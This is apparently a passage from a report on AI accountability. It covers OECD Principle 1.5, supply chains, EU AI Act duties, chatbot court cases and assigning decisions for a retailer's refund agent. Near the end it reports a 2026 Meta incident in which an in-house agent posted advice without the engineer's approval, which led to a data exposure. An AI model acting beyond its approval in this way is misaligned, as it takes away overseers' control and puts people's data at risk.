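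The "state of the art" can excuse people or raise the standard they are held to. If nobody can yet explain exactly why a model misread a photograph, the retailer's engineers are not at fault for failing to explain it. Once a good test for such errors becomes common, engineers who don't run it have a weaker excuse, even if they met the standard when they launched the agent.

The fourth qualifier, "their ability to act", matters most to people who work directly with the system, but it appears only in clause (c), on risk management. Clause (a) makes AI actors accountable according to their roles, the context and the state of the art. Read literally, it would let the retailer write "catch the agent's errors" into a reviewer's job description and hold her accountable for errors she had no time to catch.

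The OECD avoids this result in *Advancing accountability in AI*, a summary of a 2023 report, where it describes the principle as making each actor accountable in line with its "role, context, and ability to act". This is the fairer reading, and it agrees with the view of Grote and colleagues that accountability should match control. However, when the Council rewrote Principle 1.5 a year after that report, it did not add the phrase to clause (a).

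Ability to act also has a weakness as a basis for accountability, because people can sometimes choose to reduce it. An executive who arranged never to receive the refund agent's error reports could claim she was unable to act on them. The clause would work better if it covered abilities that someone in her role should have kept.

### Records, risks and other people

Under clause (b), traceability should let people analyse a system's outputs and let AI actors respond to "inquiry". The word "inquiry" implies that somebody will ask questions, which is as close as Principle 1.5 comes to the forum in Bovens's definition of accountability. The principle does not specify who may ask, or what happens if the answer is poor. The OECD suggests that actors can show they are accountable by documenting key decisions or allowing an audit "where justified".

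More detail comes from the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which the OECD published in 2026 to help companies put its principles into practice. Among the things it suggests recording are:

- where the data came from and how the company processed it;
- the complete code, and how to run it so as to reproduce an output;
- how people use the outputs;
- the plan for monitoring the system, with its thresholds;
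- the system's known limitations, and whether anyone has told the people affected.

With these records, an investigator could find that the refund agent refused a three-word claim about a kettle because of one line in its instructions, but she might still not know who wrote or approved that line. Clause (b) covers "decisions made during the AI system lifecycle" as well as data and processes, so a record that left out the people who made those decisions would be incomplete.

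Clause (c) extends risk management to every phase of the lifecycle, which the OECD lists as planning and design, collecting data, building or adapting a model, testing, deployment, operation and monitoring, and retirement. The retailer bought its model, so it has little influence over how the supplier collected data. The words "roles" and "ability to act" therefore have to limit the clause, or every actor would have to manage risks in phases where it has no part.

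In the guidance's glossary, the OECD uses "risk" to mean the likelihood of harm to people, the environment and society, whereas a finance director might take it to mean a possible loss to the retailer. A flaw that makes the agent refuse honest claims is therefore a risk even if it saves the company money. *Advancing accountability in AI* also says that small risks can add up to a larger one. This is easy to miss when each refused refund is worth £20.

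The last part of clause (c) calls for co-operation, "as appropriate", between AI actors, suppliers, users and other stakeholders. For example, an engineer could tell the model's supplier that the agent misjudges dark photographs, and a director could make sure that the contract lets the engineer do so.

### Is an individual user an AI actor?

The OECD's definition of AI actors covers everyone with "an active role in the AI system lifecycle", and it mentions individuals as well as organisations among those who may deploy or operate AI. But clause (c) lists "AI system users" separately, which suggests that they may not be AI actors. This matters because a reviewer or clerk has duties under Principle 1.5 only if she is an AI actor.

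The broad reading counts users as AI actors, because the definition mentions individuals and operation is one of the lifecycle's phases. A reviewer who approves or refuses refunds, for example, is helping to operate the system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adapted its AI lifecycle from the OECD's, and NIST's *Appendix A* includes "end users" among the AI actors involved in deployment.

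Users could be AI actors even though clause (c) mentions them separately, because the categories in that list overlap. The OECD counts models as a kind of "AI knowledge", so a company that builds and sells a model is both an AI actor and a supplier of AI knowledge, although the clause lists the two separately.

The narrow reading excludes users. When the OECD proposed the co-operation clause in 2024, it distinguished "other AI actors" from "upstream and downstream actors" and put users in the second group. The 2026 guidance places users outside the lifecycle. In its notes, the OECD describes AI actors as enterprises and explains that "deploying" a system, in its principles, means making it available for use, whereas in EU law it means putting the system to use. A clerk who works with the refund agent therefore does not deploy it in the OECD's sense.

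If users count as AI actors, the reviewer is accountable for the agent's functioning, within the limits of her role. So is a lawyer who files cases invented by a chatbot, which seems right. But an employer could also cite the principle to put a reviewer in a moral crumple zone, where she takes the blame for failures she had little power to prevent. Somebody planning a holiday with a chatbot would, in theory, need "a systematic risk management approach". The principle's qualifiers would reduce that duty to almost nothing, so the drafters probably did not have such users in mind.

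If users are not AI actors, the reviewer is only a stakeholder. Other people owe her information about the system, and the retailer answers for how it uses her work. This protects her, but it would also free the lawyer of any duty under the principle. Even the retailer might claim to be an exempt user if it had bought a finished refund agent and merely switched it on. In its 2026 guidance, the OECD partly closes that gap by expecting companies that use AI to look for and address risks.

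The definition of "AI actor" makes most sense if it depends on what a person does. A reviewer who decides refunds plays an active role in operating the agent. A clerk who reads its decisions out to customers mostly does not, and a customer does not at all. The clerk would become an AI actor if her manager let her change the agent's settings. The guidance applies the term to enterprises, but that is only weak evidence against this reading, because the OECD wrote the guidance for enterprises and had little reason to discuss individuals. The OECD has not said which reading it intends. In 2024 it reported that the definition was "still fit for purpose" and did not change it.

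### From the principle to people inside a company

The OECD released its due diligence guidance for responsible AI at the 2026 AI summit in India, according to *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) from Australia's National Contact Point (AusNCP), a government office that promotes responsible business conduct. All OECD members, 17 partner governments and the EU back the guidance, according to the OECD's *AI risks and incidents*. It is voluntary and adapts to AI the six steps the OECD already recommends to multinational companies for dealing with harm they may be involved in.

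Step 1.2, on internal management, comes closest to setting out who inside a company should do what. The OECD suggests that senior management oversee AI due diligence (finding and addressing possible harm) and that the board take responsibility for responsible conduct in AI more broadly. It also suggests giving duties to staff in the relevant departments, especially those "whose actions and decisions are most likely to increase or decrease risks". Its examples include development teams, people who gather or label data, and people who buy products and services.

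The organisation would therefore choose staff by their influence over risk rather than their rank. At the retailer, they would be the engineer who writes the agent's instructions, the head of returns who sets the £150 limit and the buyer who chose the model. A reviewer would have fewer duties, and a clerk fewer still. Those who favour one accountable executive and those who favour many can both find support here, since senior managers keep the oversight while other people have their own duties.

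The OECD also wants companies to document these roles and the lines of communication between them, and to share this information with staff throughout the business. The clerk who saw the refund agent refunding worn clothes would then have known whom to call. The OECD recommends preparing a response plan for such incidents before deployment, so that each person on the response team knows which decisions are "theirs to make".

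Step 1.2 also suggests two measures for problems that a named sponsor does not solve. The first is to link staff appraisals to responsible conduct, which could offset a bonus that depends only on savings. The second is a complaint or whistleblowing procedure, which would give a reviewer somewhere else to take her warnings if her manager ignored them. Step 1.2 does not cover how many cases a reviewer should have to check in a day.

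All of this applies to employees only through their employer, because the OECD addresses the guidance to enterprises. The OECD describes Step 1.2's assignments as practical examples that will not suit every company. If the retailer never assigns the head of returns any duty, only the retailer has departed from the guidance, because she had no duty to perform.

Anyone, including an employee or a trade union, can complain to a National Contact Point about whether a company has followed the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises, on which the guidance rests. The OECD explains that the contact point offers mediation, must issue a final statement and may make recommendations. In Bovens's terms, it is a forum, though a mild one, and again only the company has to appear before it. A customer could use it to question a multinational retailer, but not the engineer, about the retailer's refund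 agent.

### Who decides what a role includes?

Principle 1.5 can apply to a director, an engineer and a reviewer because it holds each accountable "based on their roles" without defining those roles. That also makes it hard to use when they disagree about what their roles are. For example, the engineers might say that catching misread photographs is the reviewers' job, while the head of returns says that the engineers should have built something more accurate.

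Who is accountable depends on whether roles are defined by company documents or by what people actually do and can change. An engineering manager can move accountability to the reviewers by adding a line to their instructions only if the documents define the roles. The OECD says that actors are accountable in accordance with "their roles and applicable regulatory frameworks", so national law may settle some disputes, but few laws deal with who should catch a refund agent's errors. For dealings between companies, the OECD says that "one enterprise's responsibility should not be shifted to others", but nothing in Principle 1.5 applies that rule to two departments of the same company.

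The best defence of this vagueness is that the OECD was writing for dozens of legal systems, which differ on what directors owe their companies, when employees are personally liable and how far employers are liable for their employees' mistakes. British regulators approve named senior managers in financial firms, while Australia lets a government agency split the role of accountable official among several people. If the OECD had prescribed one arrangement, some governments would have had to change their laws or refuse to adhere. The OECD also has no court to interpret a detailed rule. In its guidance, it tells companies that their first obligation is to obey domestic law and that they can adapt the recommended steps to local rules.

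Loose wording may also last longer. The OECD had to rewrite its definition of an AI system after four years, partly to make clear that it covered systems that generate content, but it did not need to change its definition of an AI actor. A list of job titles from 2019 would probably have left out the people who now write instructions for AI agents.

This flexibility makes it hard to tell whether anyone is complying. In 2024 the OECD reported progress on Principle 1.5 and cited codes of conduct, new supervisory bodies, and laws or bills that required documentation. These show that governments have acted on the principle, but not that a company has ever had to answer for an AI system because of it. In *New OECD due diligence guidance for responsible AI*, OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, welcomed the guidance's six-step approach but was disappointed that the text does not identify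 AI's many risks to people and the environment. The OECD deliberately leaves each company to work out which risks matter most, so that the guidance will not go out of date.

The defence explains why the OECD does not say which employee should do what, but it is a less convincing reason for having no test when roles are in dispute. The Council could add "ability to act" to clause (a), as the OECD's own summary does, without favouring any country's laws. The reviewers could then reply that they had 2.4 minutes per case and no way to change the agent, and the engineering manager would have to explain why the reviewers were at fault.

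## How does accountability work along a chain of companies?

If the retailer's engineers and its head of returns disagree about who should catch misread photographs, the chief operating officer can decide, but she has no such authority over the company that made the model.

### From the model to the customer

IMDA divides the companies and people behind an AI agent into model developers, platform providers, tool providers, application builders, deployers and end users. Suppose the retailer bought a basic refund agent from a software company, which had built it on another company's model. The deployment chain might look like this:

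| Link | In the refund example | What it controls | What it cannot easily see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the model | The model's training, testing and updates | The returns policy; the photographs customers send |
| Platform provider | The cloud company that hosts the model | Access, price and which versions stay available | What the agent decides |
| Tool provider | The payment company whose system the agent uses | How a payment works | Why the agent paid or refused |
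| Application builder | The software company | The agent's basic steps; the reviewers' screen | The model's training; how many reviewers the retailer employs |
| Deployer | The retailer | The agent's instructions, the £150 limit and staffing | The model's training and many of its known faults |
| Employee or customer | A reviewer, or someone with a broken kettle | One decision or one claim | Almost everything above |

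A company can have several of these roles. The retailer's engineers rewrite the agent's instructions, so the retailer does some of the application builder's work. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) collects real examples from news reports, press releases and company blogs. IBM rents OpenAI's models for clients whose applications need a larger model, and ByteDance has used OpenAI's models through a licence for Microsoft's cloud. In such arrangements, the company that uses a model may have no contract with the company that made it.

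### The accountability horizon

In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argued that accountability research had focused too much on single organisations. Companies increasingly assemble products from services that other companies run, and each supplier keeps control of its own part. This makes the problem of many hands harder to solve, because the people involved work for different companies that may not know of one another.

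Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what a company can see its "accountability horizon". A company usually knows which companies it deals with directly, and perhaps which ones those companies deal with, but little beyond that. Even a supplier the company knows well may not disclose how it tested its model.

Risk assessment is difficult along a chain of companies because each company has only part of the necessary knowledge. A developer may know that its model misreads dark photographs but not that a retailer uses it to judge broken kettles, and the retailer may not know about the problem with dark photographs. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no company has enough knowledge or control to assess the risks reliably. Even a careful assessment can go out of date when the developer updates the model.

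Better disclosure would solve only part of the problem. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that suppliers may keep a risk confidential or not know about it, and that some risks arise only when several companies' technologies interact. For example, the model might describe a dark photograph as "possibly damaged", and the software company's agent might treat any uncertainty as a reason to refuse. Neither company would find this fault by testing its own product alone.

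Companies in a chain also differ in power. A large AI supplier has many customers and depends little on any one of them, but each customer may need the supplier for something essential. The supplier can therefore offer a take-it-or-leave-it contract, disclaim liability for what happens when people use its service, and reserve the right to change or withdraw it. Cobbe and colleagues see this as an extension of the pattern Nissenbaum described in the 1990s, because a company that runs its software on its own computers also keeps control of the software after the sale. They thought Amazon, Microsoft and Google were becoming essential to many chains, partly through ordinary cloud services.

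Cen and colleagues provide some evidence of this concentration. They used a language model to extract relationships between organisations from more than 13,000 documents, dated from November 2022 to October 2026. The best-connected tenth of companies held about 80% of the recorded ties. Another measure adds the squares of all the companies' shares of ties:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

Its inverse, 1/H, is the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same concentration. Ties involving AI models were spread over 1,204 companies but were as concentrated as if about 28 companies had shared them equally. Concentration has mostly risen since the end of 2023, although the number of companies has grown.

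Cen and colleagues warn that their rankings are skewed because their searches started from 36 large model providers, which made those companies likely to look central. They also counted relationships rather than money, and expect that weighting companies by revenue would show even more concentration.

In 2023, Cobbe and colleagues noted that customers could reach OpenAI's commercial services only through Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI now offers its models through Google's cloud as well. A choice of cloud companies may get the retailer a better price, but it would still depend on the same developer for information about dark photographs.

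### The OECD's three groups

Cobbe and colleagues want accountability to follow what each company in a chain actually does and controls, but they do not offer a procedure for working that out. The OECD offers one in its 2026 due diligence guidance, which begins by sorting companies into three groups:

- **Group 1** supplies inputs, such as data, data labelling, code, computing power, chips and money.
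- **Group 2** designs, builds, adapts, tests, deploys or operates AI systems.
- **Group 3** uses AI systems in its operations, products or services, and includes manufacturers and banks.

The groups overlap. The developer arguably belongs to both Group 1 and Group 2. The retailer is in Group 3 because it uses the refund agent, and probably also in Group 2 because its engineers adapt it.

The OECD suggests different steps for each group. An input supplier should find out which of its customers and partners develop AI, and what kinds of system they make. A company in Group 2 should keep a register of its systems, test them, and look more closely at high-risk customers before selling to them. A company in Group 3 should list everything it uses AI for and decide which uses need closer study. It should then ask the suppliers of its riskier systems which harms they have found and what they have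 done about them. If possible, it could also run its own tests. For example, the retailer could give the agent 200 old claims with known answers, half of them with dark photographs, and compare the results.

### Causing, contributing and being linked

What a company should do about a particular harm depends on how it is involved. The OECD distinguishes three kinds of involvement.

| Involvement | When it applies | What the OECD expects |
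|---|---|---|
| Causing | The company's own activities produce the harm | Stop or prevent the harm, and remedy any that has happened |
| Contributing | Its activities combine with others' to cause the harm, or they cause, facilitate or encourage another organisation to do so; the contribution must be substantial | Stop or prevent its own contribution, remedy its share, and use leverage to reduce the remaining risk |
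| Directly linked | A business relationship connects its products, services or operations to the harm | Use leverage to get the other organisation to prevent or reduce the harm and to help provide a remedy |

Leverage is the ability to change another organisation's conduct. A customer might use it by promising future orders or threatening to leave, and a supplier might use it by restricting updates or access to its servers. A company that is only linked to a harm does not itself have to pay for the remedy.

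The OECD illustrates contribution with an invented Company X, which sells an AI system for monitoring workers. The system analyses camera footage, emails and internal messages, and flags behaviour such as fatigue or frequent criticism of the employer. Company A installs it in a warehouse, despite reports that authorities have fined Company A for unlawful union-busting and for monitoring workers without their informed consent. Company A then uses the system's analysis of employees' attitudes in deciding to dismiss people it believes are organising a union.

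Company A causes this harm, and Company X contributes to it. The OECD reasons that X designed a system whose intended use was likely to cause harm and did not include sufficient safeguards. X also sold it to a customer whose record made the harm more likely.

In the other version, an academic institution gets access to the same system for a study of worker productivity, but also uses it to monitor its own employees without their informed consent. The OECD concludes that X did not substantially facilitate this harm, because the institution's reported use was unlikely to cause harm and X had no reason to foresee that this customer was high-risk.

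The system and its missing safeguards are the same in both versions, so the result depends on what X could have expected of its customer. This test is reasonable for a product with legitimate uses, because no seller can detect every customer who misdescribes its plans. But the institution's employees have no more protection from secret monitoring than the warehouse workers had. A safeguard in the product, such as a notice on each monitored worker's screen, would have helped both groups regardless of what X knew about the customer.

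A test based on foresight could also reward sellers who ask few questions. The OECD reduces this danger by recommending "know your customer" checks, so X could not easily defend itself by claiming it didn't know about fines that a short search would have revealed.

The OECD does not classify X's involvement in the second version any further. Its definition suggests that X is still directly linked, because X's product and customer connect it to the harm. In that case, X should press the institution to stop the monitoring, and could suspend the institution's access.

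A company's involvement in a harm can change over time. In another scenario, Company Y buys labelled images to train a system that detects a form of skin cancer. Many of the supplier's workers report that labelling graphic images has damaged their mental health, and the supplier gives them no support. Y is directly linked to this harm but does not cause or contribute to it. The OECD says that Y may become a contributor if it keeps buying from the supplier and does nothing to reduce the risk, but it does not set a deadline. The reason is presumably that Y now knows about the harm and keeps paying for the work that produces it. By the same reasoning, X could become a contributor if it learned about the academic institution's monitoring and left the system running.

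### Three faults in the refund agent

Suppose the model's developer knows that the model often misses damage in dark photographs but leaves this out of its documentation. As a result, the refund agent wrongly refuses refunds to 20 customers a day. The developer contributes to the harm, because its silence left the retailer unable to guard against the fault. The retailer also contributes to the harm, or arguably causes it, because it refuses the refunds. The OECD does not mention knowledge in its definition of causing a harm, so the retailer could not cite the developer's silence as a reason to keep customers' money.

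If the developer had published a clear warning and the retailer's engineers had ignored it, the developer might only be linked to the harm, no longer contributing to it. But if the developer's sales staff had recommended the model for judging damage claims despite the warning, the developer would probably still be contributing.

The OECD expects each contributor to remedy its own share of the harm but gives no method for calculating the shares. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes four factors: each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. In this case, the developer had the knowledge and could have prevented much of the harm with one sentence in its documentation, while the retailer controlled the refusals. This suggests that the developer should bear most of the cost of the remedy until complaints reveal the pattern to the retailer, and that the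 retailer should bear most of it afterwards.

The retailer sets the spending limit. Suppose the head of returns raises the limit for automatic decisions from £150 to £500 to save reviewers' time. The agent then refuses a customer's honest £400 claim for a cooker, though a reviewer would have paid it. The retailer causes this harm. Any extra fraud would be a loss to the retailer itself, and the OECD's test is not mainly about such losses.

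The developer's model was used in refusing the cooker claim, so the developer is arguably linked to this harm too. On that reading, almost every company in a chain is linked to almost every harm. The OECD keeps this manageable by letting companies deal first with the most severe and most likely harms. It would be unlikely to expect a developer with thousands of customers to check each one's refund limit.

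Finally, suppose the agent warns that a photograph is too dark to judge and suggests asking for another, but a reviewer overrides the warning and refuses the claim. The OECD's test applies to companies, so the retailer causes this harm as well. Whether the retailer may fairly blame the reviewer is a separate question, which depends on whether she had the time, information and authority to act on the warning. If the same warning appears on 30 of her 40 daily cases, she has probably learned to ignore it, and the software company that designed it may have contributed to the harm.

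### How the EU divides the duties

The OECD's test is voluntary and separate from legal liability, while the EU's AI Act divides binding duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. A retailer that built its own agent could be both provider and deployer. The Act has separate rules for makers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*).

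Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that AI agents do not automatically count as high-risk. Software that ranks job applicants does, and Article 14 requires its provider to design it so that a person can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider builds in some oversight measures and identifies others for the employer to carry out.

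Under Article 26, the employer must follow the provider's instructions and put capable people in charge of oversight. It must also monitor the software, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the software. If the software seems to put people's health, safety or rights at risk, the employer must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

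Neither the provider nor the employer can make this arrangement work alone. A well-trained recruiter cannot correct a bad ranking if the provider's screen shows her only a score, and a more informative screen is of little use if the employer gives her 30 seconds per applicant.

Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on an existing one, substantially modifies one, or adapts another kind of system for a high-risk purpose. The retailer would become a provider, for example, if it adapted its refund agent to rank job applicants.

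In 2023, Cobbe and colleagues objected that the draft of this rule could make a customer responsible for training and testing it had no part in, while the company that had developed the system would have no obligations. The law now requires the original provider to cooperate. Gardhouse and colleagues report that, after amendments in 2026, the provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing.

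The original provider is exempt from these duties if it has "clearly specified" that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception could seriously weaken the rule, since any cautious company can add that sentence to its contracts. The European Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk are stricter about disclaimers. Under them, a provider of a general-purpose system cannot avoid the high-risk category with a line in its terms of service if its other materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable.

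None of these three articles applies yet. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They delay the rules for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit assessment, until 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028.

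Other parts of the Act already apply:

- Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had to give documentation to companies that build systems on them. The software company could use this duty to ask about dark photographs, but the retailer would depend on the software company to pass the answer on.
- Transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. Among other things, providers have to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI.
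- Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent or material showing child sexual abuse. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, explains that the ban covers using such systems as well as marketing them.

### An airline's chatbot and a vendor's hiring software

Ordinary consumer and contract law will usually matter more to a refund agent than the AI Act. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page on the website correctly stated that the airline did not accept claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to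 pay.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

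Moffatt did not need to find out who built the chatbot or which company made the mistake. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would also apply to a retailer whose agent misstated the returns policy.

A vendor may also have to answer to people who never chose its product. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring software, and they all rejected him. In *Mobley v. Workday*, he sued the vendor instead of the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

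In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco let much of the case proceed. She held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleged, the employers had delegated rejecting applicants to its software. He had received one rejection before 2 a.m., less than an hour after applying, which made it plausible that software had made the decision. She rejected his separate argument that Workday was an employment agency.

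In May 2025, at a preliminary stage, Lin let the age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Two months later she included people screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired. These rulings concern who can sue whom. They do not establish that the software discriminated, and Workday denies that it did.

The rulings do not excuse the employers, and applicants may still be able to sue them. They also suggest that a vendor faces more legal risk as its customers let its software make more of the decisions.

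### What contracts can and cannot shift

A contract can settle which company ultimately pays. The retailer could ask the software company to cover the cost of wrong refusals caused by its product. It could also ask for advance notice of model updates, access to logs and a minimum level of accuracy, which the law may not guarantee.

But the contract cannot take away a customer's claim against the retailer, because the customer never agreed to it. And although the software company can promise to disclose all known faults, it cannot warn the retailer about the dark photographs if it has not heard about them itself.

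In data protection law, too, the EU's Court of Justice has consistently held that the facts outweigh contractual labels. According to Cobbe and colleagues, AI suppliers often call themselves "processors" of their customers' data, a role with lighter duties, even when they use the data to improve their own products. The court's position helps only if a regulator or claimant challenges the label.

The AI Act lets companies divide some responsibilities by contract. When Article 25 takes effect, the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components will generally have to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. A company that puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system will be able to agree that the original provider keeps the legal duties.

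A promise to pay often has a cap. Suppose 20 honest customers a day lose an average of £60 each because their photographs are dark, and the retailer takes 90 days to notice. By then it owes 1,800 customers a total of £108,000. If its contract limits the software company's liability to a year's fees of £40,000, the retailer must pay the remaining £68,000 itself. The software company also has little financial reason to prevent losses above the cap.

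IMDA advises deployers to settle each party's obligations on security, performance and data protection in the contract. If gaps remain, the deployer should reconsider whether using the agent fits its risk tolerance, because the deployer remains accountable for what the agent does.

IMDA also warns that agents from other companies can be opaque. A deployer may not know what information an agent relies on, what it infers from conversations, or how its supplier stores and uses the data. IMDA recommends asking the supplier to disclose the agent's capabilities and its handling of data. It also recommends checking for technical controls:

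- access keys that open only the systems the agent needs;
- a separate identity for each agent, so that the deployer can tell which one acted;
- logs of the tools the agent used and the data it accessed.

If the supplier cannot provide these, the deployer should consider another supplier, build its own agent or give this one less to do. The retailer might let an opaque agent answer questions about the returns policy but keep it away from payment details. This is practical for a small company because it doesn't need the supplier's permission to limit what an agent can access.

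A small company is much less likely to change the supplier's behaviour. The OECD accepts that leaving a supplier may be impossible when only a few companies make general-purpose models or advanced chips. It calls such companies "control points" because many others depend on them. Customers could check whether these companies do proper due diligence, instead of investigating everyone else in the chain. Customers that cannot leave should record the problem, keep monitoring the supplier and review the decision when circumstances change. They can also put joint pressure on the supplier through an industry association, as long as they respect competition law.

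A large supplier has more leverage over its customers than they have over it. Because they depend on its product, it can dictate terms and cut off a customer that misuses the product. Company X could probably stop the academic institution's secret monitoring in an afternoon, whereas Company Y might need months to improve conditions at its data supplier.

### The case for a voluntary instrument

Besides criticising the guidance for failing to identify AI's many risks, OECD Watch says it does not draw attention to governments as users of AI, or as possible misusers in repressive states. OECD Watch also objects that the OECD only implies that other laws and standards have gaps, especially on consulting affected people and on remedy. The OECD could have spelled out these gaps, it argues, and urged governments to build on the guidance's six steps.

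The first complaint is strong. A company selling surveillance software to a police force may need different checks from one selling it to a warehouse, and may have almost no leverage over a state. The OECD lists law enforcement among the high-risk uses and tells companies to consider avoiding or leaving places where they cannot respect human rights, but its worked example of surveillance involves a private employer. The second complaint is partly about tactics, since pointing out flaws in members' laws could have made the guidance harder for governments to approve.

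Voluntary guidance can cover more of the chain than most laws do. The OECD includes investors, cloud companies and data labelling firms in its guidance, and asks companies to prevent harm and to provide or support a remedy. OECD Watch values this breadth and the attention to affected people at every step. Companies can also follow the guidance now, a year before the EU's main high-risk duties begin, and use one procedure across several countries.

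The OECD also expects responsible companies to find it easier to raise money, win customers and enter foreign markets. This commercial argument may persuade companies that sell to cautious buyers, such as a software company bidding for a bank's business. It is less likely to persuade Company X, whose customers may want the surveillance system because it helps them find union organisers.

Voluntary standards can gain force in other ways. The OECD notes that laws increasingly incorporate or refer to its expectations, and it encourages companies to include those expectations in contracts. OECD Watch recommends that campaigners cite the OECD's guidance in complaints on behalf of people harmed by AI. A warehouse worker could use the guidance to ask Company X why it sold the system to Company A, but she would need a court or a regulator to make Company X pay her.

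## How can an organisation assign control and accountability role by role?

When assigning accountability for an AI system, it is safer to list the decisions first and then identify who makes each one, because somebody makes each decision, or lets it go by default, whether or not it is in a job description. The more obvious method is to write a few duties beside each job title on the organisation chart. At the retailer, this might produce the line "the head of returns is responsible for the refund agent". Everyone could agree to that and still not know who may switch the agent off at three in the morning.

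### Start from the decisions

Seven kinds of decision largely determine what an AI system does to people:

- approving the use;
- setting limits on what the system may do;
- granting it access to data, money or other systems;
- releasing a change to its model or instructions;
- approving a particular action;
- stopping it;
- compensating someone it has harmed.

For each decision, the organisation names one person who is accountable for it, though others may advise or do the work. It then checks whether that person has the information and time to make the decision, the skill to judge that information, and the authority to carry the decision out. It is unfair to blame a reviewer or a director who lacks any of these.

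If someone lacks the information, skill or authority their role requires, the organisation can supply it or move the accountability to someone who already has it. Information is often easy to supply, since a weekly report may be enough. Skill takes longer to acquire, so moving the accountability usually makes more sense. To supply authority, a more senior person has to give up some of their own, and they may not want to.

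Sometimes neither remedy works. If nobody at the retailer can tell whether the agent reads dark photographs correctly, nobody there can competently decide to let it refuse claims based on those photographs. The agent should then pass such claims to a reviewer.

This method does not make a senior sponsor unnecessary. She can answer for any decision that nobody thought to list.

### The refund agent, decision by decision

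The second column below shows who might seem the natural choice for each decision before anyone checks.

| Decision | Natural choice | What is missing | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the use | Chief operating officer | Information: she has read "95% accurate", but not that all the test photographs were well lit | The engineers who ran the tests brief her in person on known faults |
| Set the £150 limit | Head of returns | Information: she never sees the small claims that the agent refuses | She gets a random sample of 50 refusals every week |
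| Give the agent access to the payment system | Head of returns | Skill: she cannot tell what a payment key allows | The decision moves to the head of security, who tests each key first |
| Release a new model or new instructions | Lead engineer | Authority: the supplier can update the model without asking her | The contract lets the retailer stay on the old version until she has run her tests |
| Approve a refund above £150 | The reviewer with the case | Time, on days when she works alone | The chief operating officer, who sets staffing, answers for errors due to lack of time |
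| Act on the agent's advice to staff | The clerk who asked | Information: she sees the answer but not the rule behind it | The screen shows the rule; the head of customer service answers for advice that clerks cannot check |
| Stop the agent by day | Lead engineer | Nothing | None needed |
| Stop the agent at night | Engineer on call | Authority: she has to wake the chief operating officer first | She gets written permission to stop it without asking |
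| Compensate a customer | Complaints manager | Authority: she can reverse a refusal but cannot pay for losses it caused | She gets a budget of £500 a case; the finance director decides larger claims |

In the night-time row, an engineer with permission to act alone stops the agent in five minutes, but one who has to reach the chief operating officer first may leave it running for another hour.

Stopping the agent should also be easier than restarting it. If the engineer stops it unnecessarily at midnight, about 1,300 customers wait until eight in the morning for an answer, but if she leaves a faulty agent running, some of them get a wrong answer and the retailer may never recover money paid to fraudsters. The retailer could therefore let any on-call engineer stop the agent but only the head of returns restart it. This rule would not suit a system that is dangerous to switch off suddenly,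 such as one that directs ambulances.

The engineer might also sleep through the alert. After 15 minutes without an answer, the payment software could hold all refunds until somebody responds.

### When an employee follows the agent's advice

Suppose a clerk asks the agent whether a customer can return a kettle after 40 days because it was a gift. The agent wrongly says yes, and the clerk promises a refund. If her screen showed the 30-day rule beside the answer, the head of returns can fairly ask why she ignored the rule. If the screen showed only the answer, the head of customer service should explain why clerks had to rely on it.

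The customer should not have to wait for that argument to be settled. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses apparent authority, the legal doctrine under which a company can be bound by someone it has led a reasonable customer to trust. The article applies the doctrine to customer service chatbots, but a clerk at a service desk has at least as much apparent authority. The complaints manager therefore needs the power to honour a promise that neither the agent nor the clerk had permission to make.

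Bad advice can do much more damage inside a company. In March 2026 an engineer at Meta asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted a reply without the engineer's approval, according to The Information. When an employee followed the advice, it exposed large amounts of company and user data to staff who were not authorised to see it. The exposure lasted over two hours according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, and nearly two hours according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026). Meta confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled".

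Blame should also take into account the decisions to let the agent post to the forum without approval and to let one employee's change expose sensitive data without a second check. Neither decision has a named owner in the published accounts. The share of the blame that falls on the employee who followed the advice depends on whether they could have tested it before acting on it.

### Responsibility charts

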